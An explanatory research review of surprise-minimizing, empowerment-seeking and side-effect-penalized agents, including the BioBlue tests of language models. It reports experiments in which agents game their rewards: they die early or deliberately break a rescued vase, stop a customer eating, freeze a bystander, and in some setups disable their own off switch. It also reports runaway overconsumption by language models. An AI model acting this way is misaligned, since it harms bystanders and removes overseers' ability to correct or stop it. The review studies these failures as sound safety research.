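| Result | Utility | Probability in the model | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 3 | 8/14 | 0.81 bits |
| Meadow | 2 | 4/14 | 1.81 bits |
| Car park | 1 | 2/14 | 2.81 bits |

These probabilities reflect how much the agent likes each outcome, not how likely the outcome is. Even if the field is almost certain to become a car park, the car park has the longest description because the agent likes it least.

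In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how this could work for a goal such as making paperclips, where utility has no upper limit but no description can be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth replied that every description is then infinitely long, but some are still longer than others by a definite number of bits. Only these differences affect the agent's choices.

The equivalence is valid for any goal, so it doesn't imply that every agent prefers predictable outcomes. We can check this with the earlier choice between a sure 100 and even odds of 80 or 120. The table counts bits relative to the best result for each goal. The linear maximizer has no best result, so its bits are counted relative to 100.

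| Goal and code | Bits for a sure 100 | Average bits for the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 100; a miss of 20 adds 4 bits | 0 | 4 |
| As much as possible; each extra 10 saves 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| As much as possible up to 100; each 10 short adds 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Reach at least 110; failure adds 10 bits | 10 | 5 |

All four agents minimize surprise under their own models, but the linear maximizer would give up nothing to get the steadier result, and the agent that needs 110 prefers the gamble.

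### Does minimizing description length reduce variety?

Wentworth goes on to split the expected description length into two parts:

expected description length = entropy + divergence

The entropy measures how unpredictable the actual results of the agent's actions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence counts the extra bits needed because the code is designed for the agent's preferred distribution rather than the real one. Wentworth describes reducing these two terms as making the world more predictable and making it resemble the model, which sounds like a universal drive to make the world more uniform.

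But the agent minimizes only the sum of entropy and divergence. Suppose one plan for a field is certain to produce a car park, while another is equally likely to produce an orchard or a meadow. The first plan has no entropy and a divergence of 2.81 bits, for a total of 2.81 bits. The second has 1 bit of entropy and a divergence of 0.31 bits, for a total of 1.31 bits, so the agent chooses it even though its outcome is less predictable.

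The entropy also depends on which variables we include. Wentworth imagines an agent that can settle a result by tossing a coin or rolling a die. If we describe only the result, its entropy is 1 bit with the coin and about 2.6 bits with the die. Now suppose the coin is tossed and the die is rolled whichever one the agent uses. If we describe both, the entropy is about 3.6 bits either way. The agent's choices are the same under both descriptions, so the apparent incentive to make the world predictable came from the choice of variables.

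Another commenter noted that an agent with complete control would put all the probability on its favourite state, reducing the entropy to zero, but the world in that state could still be varied. For example, a theatre that fixes a programme of 300 different plays leaves no doubt about the season, but its audience still sees a different play every night. Conversely, an agent might roll a four-sided die to decide which crop will cover a whole valley. The outcome has 2 bits of entropy before the roll, but every possible result is a monoculture.

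A short description in the agent's code also doesn't mean that the object is simple. A commenter who wanted a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible objected that a blank wall is simpler. Wentworth answered that the code should give blank walls even longer descriptions than walls full of holes. A blank wall would then be very surprising, in the technical sense, to an agent that wanted pigeonholes.

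Some goals rule out very little. Another commenter, localdeity, described someone who likes a random three quarters of the states that 100 bits can distinguish. Satisfying this person leaves 99.58 bits of possibilities, so it removes less than half a bit. Wentworth considered this a merit of his measure, since someone so easily pleased is unlikely to get in anyone else's way. But the number of bits removed is a poor measure of effort. As localdeity pointed out, putting ten heavy rocks on the top shelf narrows the possibilities as much as putting them on the bottom one.

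### The dark-room problem

An old objection to Friston's principle is that organisms don't find an empty dark room and stay there, as one would expect if they minimized surprise. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* quotes an admission in one of the theory's founding papers that friends and colleagues invariably raise this objection.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a reply written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, distinguishes the entropy of the sensations themselves from their average surprise under the agent's model. A dark room minimizes the entropy, but the principle concerns the average surprise, which is low in a dark room only if evolution or experience has fitted the agent to live in one, as has happened with some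 cave animals.

For example, suppose an animal's model assigns darkness a probability of 1 in 1,024 at any moment and divides the rest equally among eight daytime scenes. Sitting in the dark produces no variety, but every moment has a surprise of 10 bits. Wandering evenly among the eight scenes produces 3 bits of variety and an average surprise of about 3 bits. To minimize surprise, the animal would therefore leave the dark for the more varied daytime scenes.

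This argument rules out staying in the dark room more clearly than it rules out monotony. Each daytime scene has a surprise of about 3 bits, so the animal would do just as well to stay in one forever as to move among them. If its model gave one scene a probability of a quarter, the animal would do best to go there and never leave.

Friston answers that the model must itself include wandering, because evolution shaped it in a changing world. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to moving on at each step, shared equally among the other seven scenes. The surprise is then 3.3 bits for staying put and 3.0 bits for moving to any particular new scene, so the animal keeps moving. It could still pace between two scenes, so a model of an ordinary life would have to be much richer.

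Thornton, the information theorist, argued that the principle then risks becoming true by definition. If the agent may have any model, then whatever it does, some model will make that behaviour unsurprising. If it has no model, the principle implies that it will go to the dark room. Friston accepted the circularity and compared it to natural selection, in which creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Clark, the philosopher, thought the principle identified something living things really have in common, but worried that it was compatible with too many ways of life to explain any particular one.

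Later writers have returned to these points. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as three concerns: whether the theory has empirical content, whether anyone can specify which surroundings an organism will seek, and whether the theory can explain exploration. Lundh discusses a recent book in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith revives the objection, arguing that the limited appeal of a dark room shows there is more to life than reducing surprise. Lundh replies, much as Friston did, that surprise is always relative to a model. This answers the charge that the principle predicts dark rooms, but not the charge that it predicts nothing about them until someone supplies the model. Its predictions about homogenization also depend on that model.

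Some defenders say that agents leave a dark room because they are optimistic about finding something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent suited to dark rooms would likewise enter one because it "optimistically" expects to end up where it belongs.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the problem to AI. If we define intelligence as maximizing an internal reward, any state of high reward could become an agent's dark room. The paper's example is an AI trained to do laundry that gets a high internal reward for cleaning dirty clothes. It might have an incentive to maintain a supply of dirty clothes, even by dirtying them itself. More generally, an agent has a reason to keep disturbances occurring if it is rewarded for correcting them rather than for their absence.

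### When an agent seeks information

Avoiding dark rooms is not the same as being curious. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates the two questions, and considers the dark-room problem a mere misunderstanding of the word "surprise". To explain curiosity, active inference uses expected free energy, which scores plans by what the agent may observe in the future. If we ignore errors in the agent's own reasoning,

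expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information gain

where the surprise is measured against the agent's preferences and the information gain is how much it expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. The agent picks the plan with the lowest score.

Lundh quotes Friston and colleagues' observation that the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the light. Suppose the room has four equally likely layouts, so turning on the light would provide 2 bits of information. The expected surprise is 3 bits in the dark and 4 bits with the light on, perhaps because the agent dislikes glare. If the agent scores each option by subtracting expected information from expected surprise and picks the lower score, the dark scores 3 and the light scores 4 − 2 = 2, so it turns on the light. Once the agent knows the layout, the light provides no more information and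 scores 4, so the agent turns it off again.

This kind of curiosity protects variety only while there is something left to learn. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, expect the information term to shrink to zero if the world is ultimately deterministic and the agent can represent its beliefs well enough. The agent is then left minimizing expected surprise, which by Wentworth's equation is ordinary utility maximization. So a curious agent might leave a forest standing while studying it, then clear it for farmland.

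The information term would not protect every kind of variety in the meantime either. A screen of random static has high entropy but reveals nothing about the rest of the world, so the term gives the agent no reason to keep it. Expected free energy can also be rewritten to include a penalty for ambiguity, meaning observations that remain random even when the agent knows the underlying state. This penalty gives the agent some reason to replace a noisy gauge or avoid places where its gauges are noisy.

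### Reaching an outcome or matching a distribution

So far, the agent has used its preferred distribution to score outcomes. An agent could instead treat the distribution as a pattern to reproduce. Suppose the distribution gives wheat, beans and pasture probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| What the agent brings about | Average surprise | Entropy | Divergence from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wheat | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
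| Wheat, beans and pasture at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0 |
| All three equally often | 1.69 | 1.58 | 0.10 |
| Always pasture | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |

All the figures are in bits, and each divergence is the average surprise minus the entropy. An agent that minimizes average surprise, or equivalently maximizes expected log-probability, always chooses wheat. An agent that minimizes divergence keeps all three, because subtracting the entropy rewards variety.

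Millidge and colleagues call these evidence objectives and divergence objectives. In a simulation, they gave agents a preferred distribution with two humps, centred on 1 and 4. The agent with an evidence objective concentrated its future outcomes in a very sharp peak at the most preferred point, while the agent with a divergence objective reproduced both humps almost exactly.

They suggest that divergence objectives might explain probability matching, a habit that looks irrational. If one option pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time. Choosing this way pays out 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, compared with 90% for always choosing the better option. They argue that the extra exploration may make up for this loss in a changing world. This is a possible explanation of the habit, but it isn't evidence that people have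 such an objective.

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020), a theoretical paper co-authored by Friston, draws the same contrast for active inference. Once an active inference agent has learned everything, it settles on the single most probable input, whereas a divergence minimizer samples from the whole distribution. Sampling this way can give the agent a larger niche, the range of situations it is prepared to live in. The two differ only if the agent can affect how random its inputs are.

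Hafner and colleagues also recommend giving agents rich models of the world, because these assign high probability to many different sequences of events. An agent with a crude model would seek out the few situations it could predict, and might make other places more like them. This is a version of Ashby's choice between more responses and fewer disturbances, so a better model might weaken the agent's incentive to simplify the world.

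How much variety a matching agent keeps also depends on α, which sets how sharp its preferences are, though α makes no difference to how Wentworth's maximizer behaves. Making the matching agent's α ten times as large raises each of the three probabilities to the tenth power before rescaling them, which gives wheat a probability of 99.4%. The agent still matches its target perfectly, but the entropy falls from 1.49 bits to about 0.05. Hafner and colleagues describe expected-utility maximizing as the limit of this process, where preferences are so sharp that they outweigh the entropy.

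A matching agent can have a reason to homogenize. If it has this sharper target and inherits a countryside divided equally among the three uses, it will remove almost all of the variety. The original target can also lead to uniformity if it applies to the whole countryside at once. The agent can then make a single random draw and plant every field accordingly, with a 50% chance of wheat everywhere. To keep the countryside mixed, the target has to specify the mixture of fields.

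Randomness in an agent's actions offers even less protection. Soft actor-critic, a common method of training agents by reward, adds a bonus for varied actions. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) proves that this method has the same objective as minimizing a generalized form of free energy, if we match the terms of the two theories in a certain way. But Millidge and colleagues classify the method as an evidence objective, whose only exploration is random. An agent can vary its actions and still make the world less varied, just as a gardener can pull up weeds in a random order and still remove them all.

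Describing agents by distributions is as general as describing them by surprise, and it has the same weakness. Hafner and colleagues point out that a divergence can trivially describe any system that has settled down if we choose whatever the system does as its target. With targets chosen this way, a valley of wheat and a rainforest would both match theirs perfectly. To predict which of them an agent would produce, we need to know its target before it acts. Researchers can do this by training the agent on an objective they wrote.

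## Experiments with agents trained for predictability, novelty, options or low impact

Researchers have trained agents on objectives like these in small simulated worlds, mostly video games and grids of squares, and watched what the agents did to their surroundings. Such experiments are good at exposing unplanned side effects, but they are poor evidence of how often real systems will have such goals. The researchers decide what an agent can do and how easy each action is, so the experiments can show the direction of an incentive but rarely how strong it would be where changing things takes effort and people resist. Most of this work dates from before 2025 and used small programs that learned a single game from scratch.

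### Rewarding an agent for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested surprise minimization directly. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and rewarded their agents for being in familiar states. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives

reward = log p(s)

where s is the state it has just reached and p is a model fitted to the states it has already seen in that episode. The reward is therefore the negative of the surprise, and the agent's own recent history supplies the model that Friston's free energy principle leaves open. The agent does best if it finds a state it can keep returning to.

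In the researchers' version of Tetris, three-square pieces fall onto a board four squares wide and ten high. The model records how often each of the 40 squares has been full. An empty board has a surprise of about 6 bits if every square has been full a tenth of the time, whereas any board has a surprise of 40 bits if every square has been full half the time. So the agent benefits from keeping the board nearly empty, which means clearing rows. After training, it played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent rewarded directly for staying alive. Two agents rewarded for novelty kept building new patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse as training went on.

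The surprise-minimizing agent learned to dodge enemies' fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid with the same goal learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. Novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal. In a maze with pursuers, the surprise-minimizing agent could escape to a safe room, but the doors to it moved between episodes. The agent did not explore enough to find the room until the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. It then searched for the doors, accepting more surprise early on so that it would face much less later.

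Most of these agents made an outcome more stable without reducing the disturbances around them. Tetris pieces still arrived in random order, enemies in Doom still threw fireballs, and the pursuers still roamed outside the safe room. In the Atari game Carnival, however, the agent homogenized the environment itself by reducing the number of moving objects.

The researchers also estimated the entropy of the states each agent visited. The table gives the difference from an agent that acts at random, averaged over three training runs.

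| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimizing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Carnival | +20.4 | −23.1 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | +5.8 |

Training an agent to minimize surprise evidently doesn't guarantee a more predictable world. In Tetris and Doom, random play produces about as much disorder as novelty seeking, so such an agent has plenty to remove. But in Berzerk it removed very little, and in River Raid it ended up with more entropy than the random agent.

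Some agents avoided disturbance by ending the game early, which was easier than learning to play well. In Doom, they learned to die as soon as possible because each new episode began in much the same state, so the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they ended the game quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower. The log-probability of a Tetris board is never above zero, so each further step could add to the agent's loss but never reduce it. The researchers responded by resetting the board without ending the episode. The agents' skilful play therefore depended partly on preventing them from ending the episode early, and an agent that could leave a disorderly place might do so before trying to make it more orderly.

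A surprise-minimizing agent has little reason to act when nothing disturbs it. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put one in a static maze, and it learned to stand still. This is much like the dark room, though the agent left the maze unchanged. The clearest case of homogenization in any of these experiments came from their other world, a grid where butterflies flew about at random. There the same kind of agent hunted the butterflies down, since fewer butterflies can form fewer arrangements.

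The agent would have treated the butterflies the same way even if it had been better at predicting them, because its model p records how often each state has occurred and ignores the order. Suppose a lamp alternates between red and green. The next colour is easy to predict, but each colour has occurred half the time, so every step has a surprise of 1 bit. If the lamp stays red instead, the surprise soon falls to almost zero. An agent that could predict and control every detail of its world would therefore still want the lamp to stay red. Like the paperclip maximizer, it does not make the world less varied in order to control it.

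Familiar surroundings don't have to be plain, though. When Berseth and colleagues started the model with a checkerboard pattern on the Tetris board, the agent built boards that resembled it.

### Steadying the behaviour of office workers

In 2021 another group applied the same reward to people, though only simulated ones. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, trained a controller that set hourly electricity prices for the workers in an office. Each simulated day, the controller saw the prices charged by the utility and announced its own, and the workers shifted their electricity use to pay less. Its reward was

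energy reward + α × surprise reward

The first part rewarded cheap electricity for the building. The second rewarded days on which demand at each hour was similar to demand at the same hour on earlier days. The researchers describe this as equivalent to minimizing day-to-day changes in people's energy use, so it penalizes variety in the workers' own behaviour. Besides a technical reason for including it, they had the workers in mind, since people may find it easier to adjust their habits in a stable system than to make sense of an unstable one.

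The best value of α was about 0.12. With it, the controller settled on a good policy after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the surprise reward, and demand varied less throughout. Both controllers ended up equally good at saving money. When α was 0.25 or more, the controller did worse than with no surprise reward, perhaps because it explored too little. When α was 0.01, the surprise reward made no real difference. In *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, Chen (2020) had found something similar in video games. A small surprise reward helped an agent cope with unfamiliar levels of one game, in which the player dodges lasers, but agents performed poorly when the surprise reward outweighed the ordinary score.

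The controller rewarded only for cheap electricity also made demand steadier as it learned, though less so than the one with the added surprise reward. Presumably it settled on prices that worked and kept announcing them, so the workers responded in much the same way each day. A cost-cutting goal can therefore reduce the variety of people's behaviour as a by-product, at least when the people are simulated by simple programs that respond only to price.

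Although demand was steadier from day to day, the workers stopped using electricity in the expensive hours and bunched their use just before them. If many buildings did this, the resulting peaks would be bad for the grid. Arnold and colleagues don't blame the surprise reward. They point out that their simulated workers were built to shift their use when prices rose, and that nothing in the controller's reward represented the grid. But the surprise reward compared each hour only with the same hour on other days, so demand could be almost identical from one day to the next and still be very uneven within each day. This resembles the case of the farmers whose income became less stable when a government stabilized grain prices.

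### Choosing between more entropy and less

Whereas the agent in the maze stood still, agents rewarded for novelty can become fixated on random noise, which is always new. Hugessen and colleagues therefore built an agent that chooses between raising and lowering entropy, depending on which it can influence more.

At the start of each episode the agent picks a direction. For that episode it is rewarded either for familiar states or for unfamiliar ones. Afterwards it receives a score for its choice of direction:

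score = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

H(agent) is the entropy of the states the agent saw in the episode, and H(random) is the average for an agent that acts at random. In later episodes, the agent chooses between raising and lowering entropy by comparing their average scores, with a bonus for whichever it has tried less. Suppose random play produces 50 bits of entropy, and the agent can lower this to 40, which scores 20%, or raise it to 75, which scores 50%. The agent settles on raising it. The researchers reasoned that a random agent doesn't respond to anything it observes, so an agent whose entropy is very different from a random agent's must be exerting some control.

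In the simple worlds, the agent chose sensibly between raising and lowering entropy. It raised entropy in the static maze, which led it to explore and find the goal, and lowered entropy in Tetris, where it learned to survive. In the butterfly world, its choice depended on how crowded the map was. On a large map with very few butterflies, it lowered entropy by catching nearly all of them. On a large map packed with butterflies, it raised entropy by avoiding them. At densities in between, it switched between raising and lowering entropy.

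On a map crowded with butterflies, a random agent catches many by accident, so leaving them alone makes the bigger difference. On a map with few butterflies, it catches almost none, so hunting them makes the bigger difference. The resulting rule is to spare butterflies where they are plentiful and wipe them out where they are scarce, roughly the opposite of what a conservationist would want.

The formula also favours whichever direction gives entropy more room to change. A board of 40 squares, each full or empty, can have at most 40 bits of entropy. If random play produces 10 bits, entropy can rise by 300% but fall by only 100%. If random play produces 35 bits, entropy can rise by only 14% but could still fall by 100%. Other things being equal, the agent would make a calm world more varied and a busy world less varied, because the formula counts a change in either direction as control.

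That is a narrow sense of control. Someone who scatters papers around an office greatly changes their entropy, but can't then find any of them. Influence over entropy also doesn't always lead to useful behaviour. It did in a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, where the agent did about as well as one rewarded with the game's own score. But in Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents that played for points produced about as much entropy as agents that acted at random, so entropy couldn't be used to tell good play from random play.

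### Why noise lowers empowerment and choice raises it

Empowerment comes closer to the ordinary meaning of control, because it measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes:

empowerment = the highest possible value of H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the entropy of the later observation S. H(S|A) is the entropy that remains once we know the agent's action A. The agent may choose its actions with whatever probabilities make H(S) − H(S|A) largest. The table gives some simple cases, in bits. Where an action "fails", the agent gets one of the other results at random.

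| What the agent can do | H(S) | H(S\|A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two certain results | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose between two results, failing 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Choose among four certain results | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose among four results, failing 10% of the time | 2 | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| Take any of four actions, with a random result each time | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Choice and noise both make the future more varied, but choice increases an agent's empowerment while noise reduces it. A 10% failure rate removes almost half of the empowerment that two actions provide. But an agent with four actions this unreliable still has more empowerment than one with two reliable actions, so an agent that seeks empowerment would accept some noise to gain options.

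Some noise doesn't reduce an agent's empowerment. Suppose the agent also sees a coin land heads or tails, whatever it does. Both terms rise by 1 bit, so empowerment, the difference between them, stays the same. An agent rewarded for familiar states would prefer the coin to stay still, but one that wants empowerment gains nothing by stopping it. Similarly, if someone swaps an agent's two levers at random each morning, but a light indicates which lever is which, the agent keeps its full bit of empowerment. An agent that wants empowerment therefore has a reason to remove only the variety that makes the effects of its actions less certain and that it can't allow for in advance.

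Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, gave agents the objective of maximizing empowerment in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. The agents rebuilt the world even though they had no task. Agents with different bodies left recognizably different structures, which the researchers compare to the ruins of Machu Picchu, where stairs and doorways show that the builders had human bodies. Agents that faced hazards altered their surroundings to survive, and made more of the world accessible to themselves. Because the researchers estimated empowerment from random samples, agents adapted to the same challenge in different ways.

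These agents created options, but the experiment could not have shown whether they would also suppress noise, because each action had one definite result and H(S|A) was always zero. Empowerment was therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could reach, so an agent able to reach 1,024 states had 10 bits. An irregular landscape would be worth keeping if the agent could climb all over it; otherwise it would be worth rebuilding.

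Rebuilding can also benefit others. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), an earlier paper on the same kind of simulation, reports that a similar agent that replaced the first one kept the gain in empowerment. The paper suggests that a group of such agents could rebuild a world to their common benefit, as insects build a hive. But this depends on the agents being alike. Stairs, for example, add options for people who can climb them but not for someone in a wheelchair.

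### When helping one person takes options from another

Like Heitzig and Potham, some researchers want AI assistants to increase people's options, measured as empowerment, instead of guessing their goals. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examines how such assistants affect other people nearby.

The researchers generated 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid, each with walls, movable boxes, an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and bystander were simulated people, each trying to reach a goal. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind was rewarded for anything that happened to the bystander. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if they had less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant acting at random. The table gives the share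 of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two kinds of assistant could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. More capable assistants were not always worse for bystanders. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to empower the user, and so is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

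The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways, none of which required a preference about how predictable the bystander was. Some narrowed a passage with boxes and then stood in the gap. Others stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would never help the user.

Freezing may be different, because assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Assistants that maximized empowerment calculated the user's future options assuming the bystander would move at random, so they had already allowed for the movement and had less reason to stop it.

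If the hypothesis is right, an agent whose goal did not mention predictability still made its surroundings less varied to gain control, as Sotala predicted. But the experiment does not show whether the assistant froze the bystander for being unpredictable or for being in the way. In the researchers' example grids, people can't walk through each other, so a bystander might block the user. Freezing them would then raise the user's average progress whether or not they were predictable, much as removing a rival would protect an agent's paperclips. Researchers could test this by having the bystander walk the same loop every time. If the assistant still froze them, unpredictability could hardly be the reason. The researchers also gave the assistant the power to freeze people and attached no penalty to using it, so the 96% is not an estimate of what a real household robot would do.

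The researchers also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment-maximizer had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But users were significantly less successful at reaching their own goals. This objective might also be hard to use around many bystanders, since the assistant would have to know what each of them could do.

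### Penalizing an agent for changing the world

Instead of counting everyone's options, designers could penalize an agent for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents whose reward at each step was

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β sets the size of the penalty. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. An agent with this penalty has a stability-seeking goal added to its task, with the world as it first found it as the set value.

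The test used a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a particular square and can take either of two equally short routes. One route leaves the belt undisturbed, while the other passes through the dish's square and pushes the dish off the belt.

One of their measures of change, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent could reach each possible state. Suppose the restaurant has 100 possible states and the dish is uneaten in 50 of them. Once the customer eats it, the agent can never reach those 50 states again. If we ignore how long it takes to reach a state, the penalty is 0.5 at every step from then on. The agent can avoid this penalty by stopping the customer from eating.

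The trained agents did this. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, agents scored 0 when penalized by relative reachability or by attainable utility, a measure of how well the agent could pursue various other goals. Agents penalized by a cruder measure, which considers only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, did not interfere. This was because they could not return to the starting state whatever they did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and made no difference.

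This is a clear case of a rule meant to make an agent harmless leading it to suppress changes made by someone else. The experiment shows the direction of the incentive better than its strength, because both routes were equally short. If seizing the dish had meant giving up some task reward, the agent might have let the customer eat, depending on β.

Krakovna and colleagues removed the incentive by changing the baseline to the state the world would have been in if the agent had done nothing all along. The customer would eat the sushi even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. With this inaction baseline, the agent achieved nearly the best possible score with all three measures. Its target is now the world as it would have been without the agent, including any changes other people make.

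But the new baseline created a different problem in a second test, which rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back so that it broke. It did this because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a side effect.

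The researchers solved this with a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. The agent may be penalized once for rescuing the vase, at the same moment it receives the reward, and it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, the penalty also compares how the situations with and without the latest action would develop if the agent then did nothing. Without this comparison, an agent could put a vase on the belt and avoid any penalty when the vase broke several steps later.

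Doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. They also tested a world where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every version of the penalty. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch under some versions that penalized only losses of ability, but not under versions that also penalized gains. A developer who adopts the inaction baseline to protect the customer's dinner may therefore also have to penalize gains to keep the agent from disabling its off switch. However, penalizing gains makes it harder for the agent to improve anything.

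Empowerment would be hard to use in place of these penalties. Krakovna and colleagues expect that an agent maximizing its own empowerment would avoid irreversible damage, but would also interfere with people to keep its options open. Penalizing an agent only for losing empowerment would miss some side effects. For example, an agent that destroyed the sushi and put a vase on the belt instead might have as much empowerment as before.

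These penalties are also hard to calculate outside a small world. The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states. A room with 100 objects, each in one of two positions, has more than 10³⁰ states, so an agent would have to use a sample or an approximation.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, had more success with a penalty based on attainable utility. The penalty made agents behave cautiously even when the other goals in the measure were randomly generated. Turner found that it also worked, without making the agent worse at its task, in larger worlds based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells whose patterns grow, move and die by simple rules.

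Such a penalty could discourage an agent from making the world more uniform in order to control it. An agent whose crane works only in still air gains power by stopping the wind, and a penalty on gains as well as losses would apply to this. The penalty would do less to protect variety that doesn't affect the agent's abilities. If none of the other goals depended on which wild flowers grew in a meadow, the agent could replace all the flowers with grass without penalty.

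## Experiments with language models given set points and limits

The researchers in those experiments built each agent's goal into the reward it was trained on. People more often give a language model a goal by describing it in a prompt. This is the model's stated goal, and its effective goal is the one that best predicts what it does. A stability-seeker's reasons to make the world less varied apply to a model only if stability is its effective goal, so it matters whether a model told to keep something stable continues to do so.

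### How two models handled four tasks

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, in text simulations lasting 100 steps. At every step, the model read the current numbers, answered with an amount to harvest or consume, and received a reward. Each model attempted each task ten times and could see the full history of the current run.

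In the harvesting task, the model takes potatoes from a stock that regrows faster the more the model leaves, up to a limit. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid large variations in consumption. In the second task, the model keeps one bodily variable near a target while random fluctuations push it up and down. Eating raises the variable, only the fluctuations lower it, and small deviations carry no penalty. The third task has two such variables, which don't affect each other. In the fourth task, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two resources, and each further unit of a resource is worth less than the one before.

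The second and third tasks have stability-seeking goals, and the last has an open-ended goal with concave utility. The project's code page, *BioBlue* by levitation-opensource, includes a verdict on each.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a stock that regrows | Partly failed | Partly failed |
| Keep one variable near its target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
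| Keep two variables near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Balance two resources | Failed | Failed, but mostly succeeded when told that balancing pays |

In the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little.

With two variables, the models often did well for dozens of steps before they stopped aiming for one of the targets. At step 41 of one run, GPT-4o mini still had both variables within 10 units of their targets of 100. It then began to consume too much of the second resource, and by step 96 that variable was 232 above its target. In the most extreme run, its consumption per step rose from 15 units to 20, 25, 30 and so on, with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units a step, and the variable stood at about 11,000. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability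 methodology blueprint*, notes that the rewards turn negative in such runs and the model ignores them.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report runaway consumption in both models, though some failures were milder. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku consumed only either 0 or 7 units, so it couldn't make up a shortfall of 3 without overshooting by 4. In Ashby's terms, it narrowed its range of responses while the disturbances stayed as varied as before.

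The balancing task went wrong in a similar way. In one run, GPT-4o mini split its ten units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and repeated 0–10 for the remaining 94 steps, even though it was told in the prompt that balancing is beneficial. It finished with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other. If the value of each resource rose with the logarithm of its total, one more unit of the smaller resource would then have been worth almost nine times as much as one more unit of the larger.

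The researchers give no failure rates. In a post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the failures because runs go wrong at different steps and in different directions. For example, if a second run had ended with the two totals reversed, each total would average 615, which would look perfectly balanced. That is a good reason not to average the runs, but the researchers could still have counted how many went wrong.

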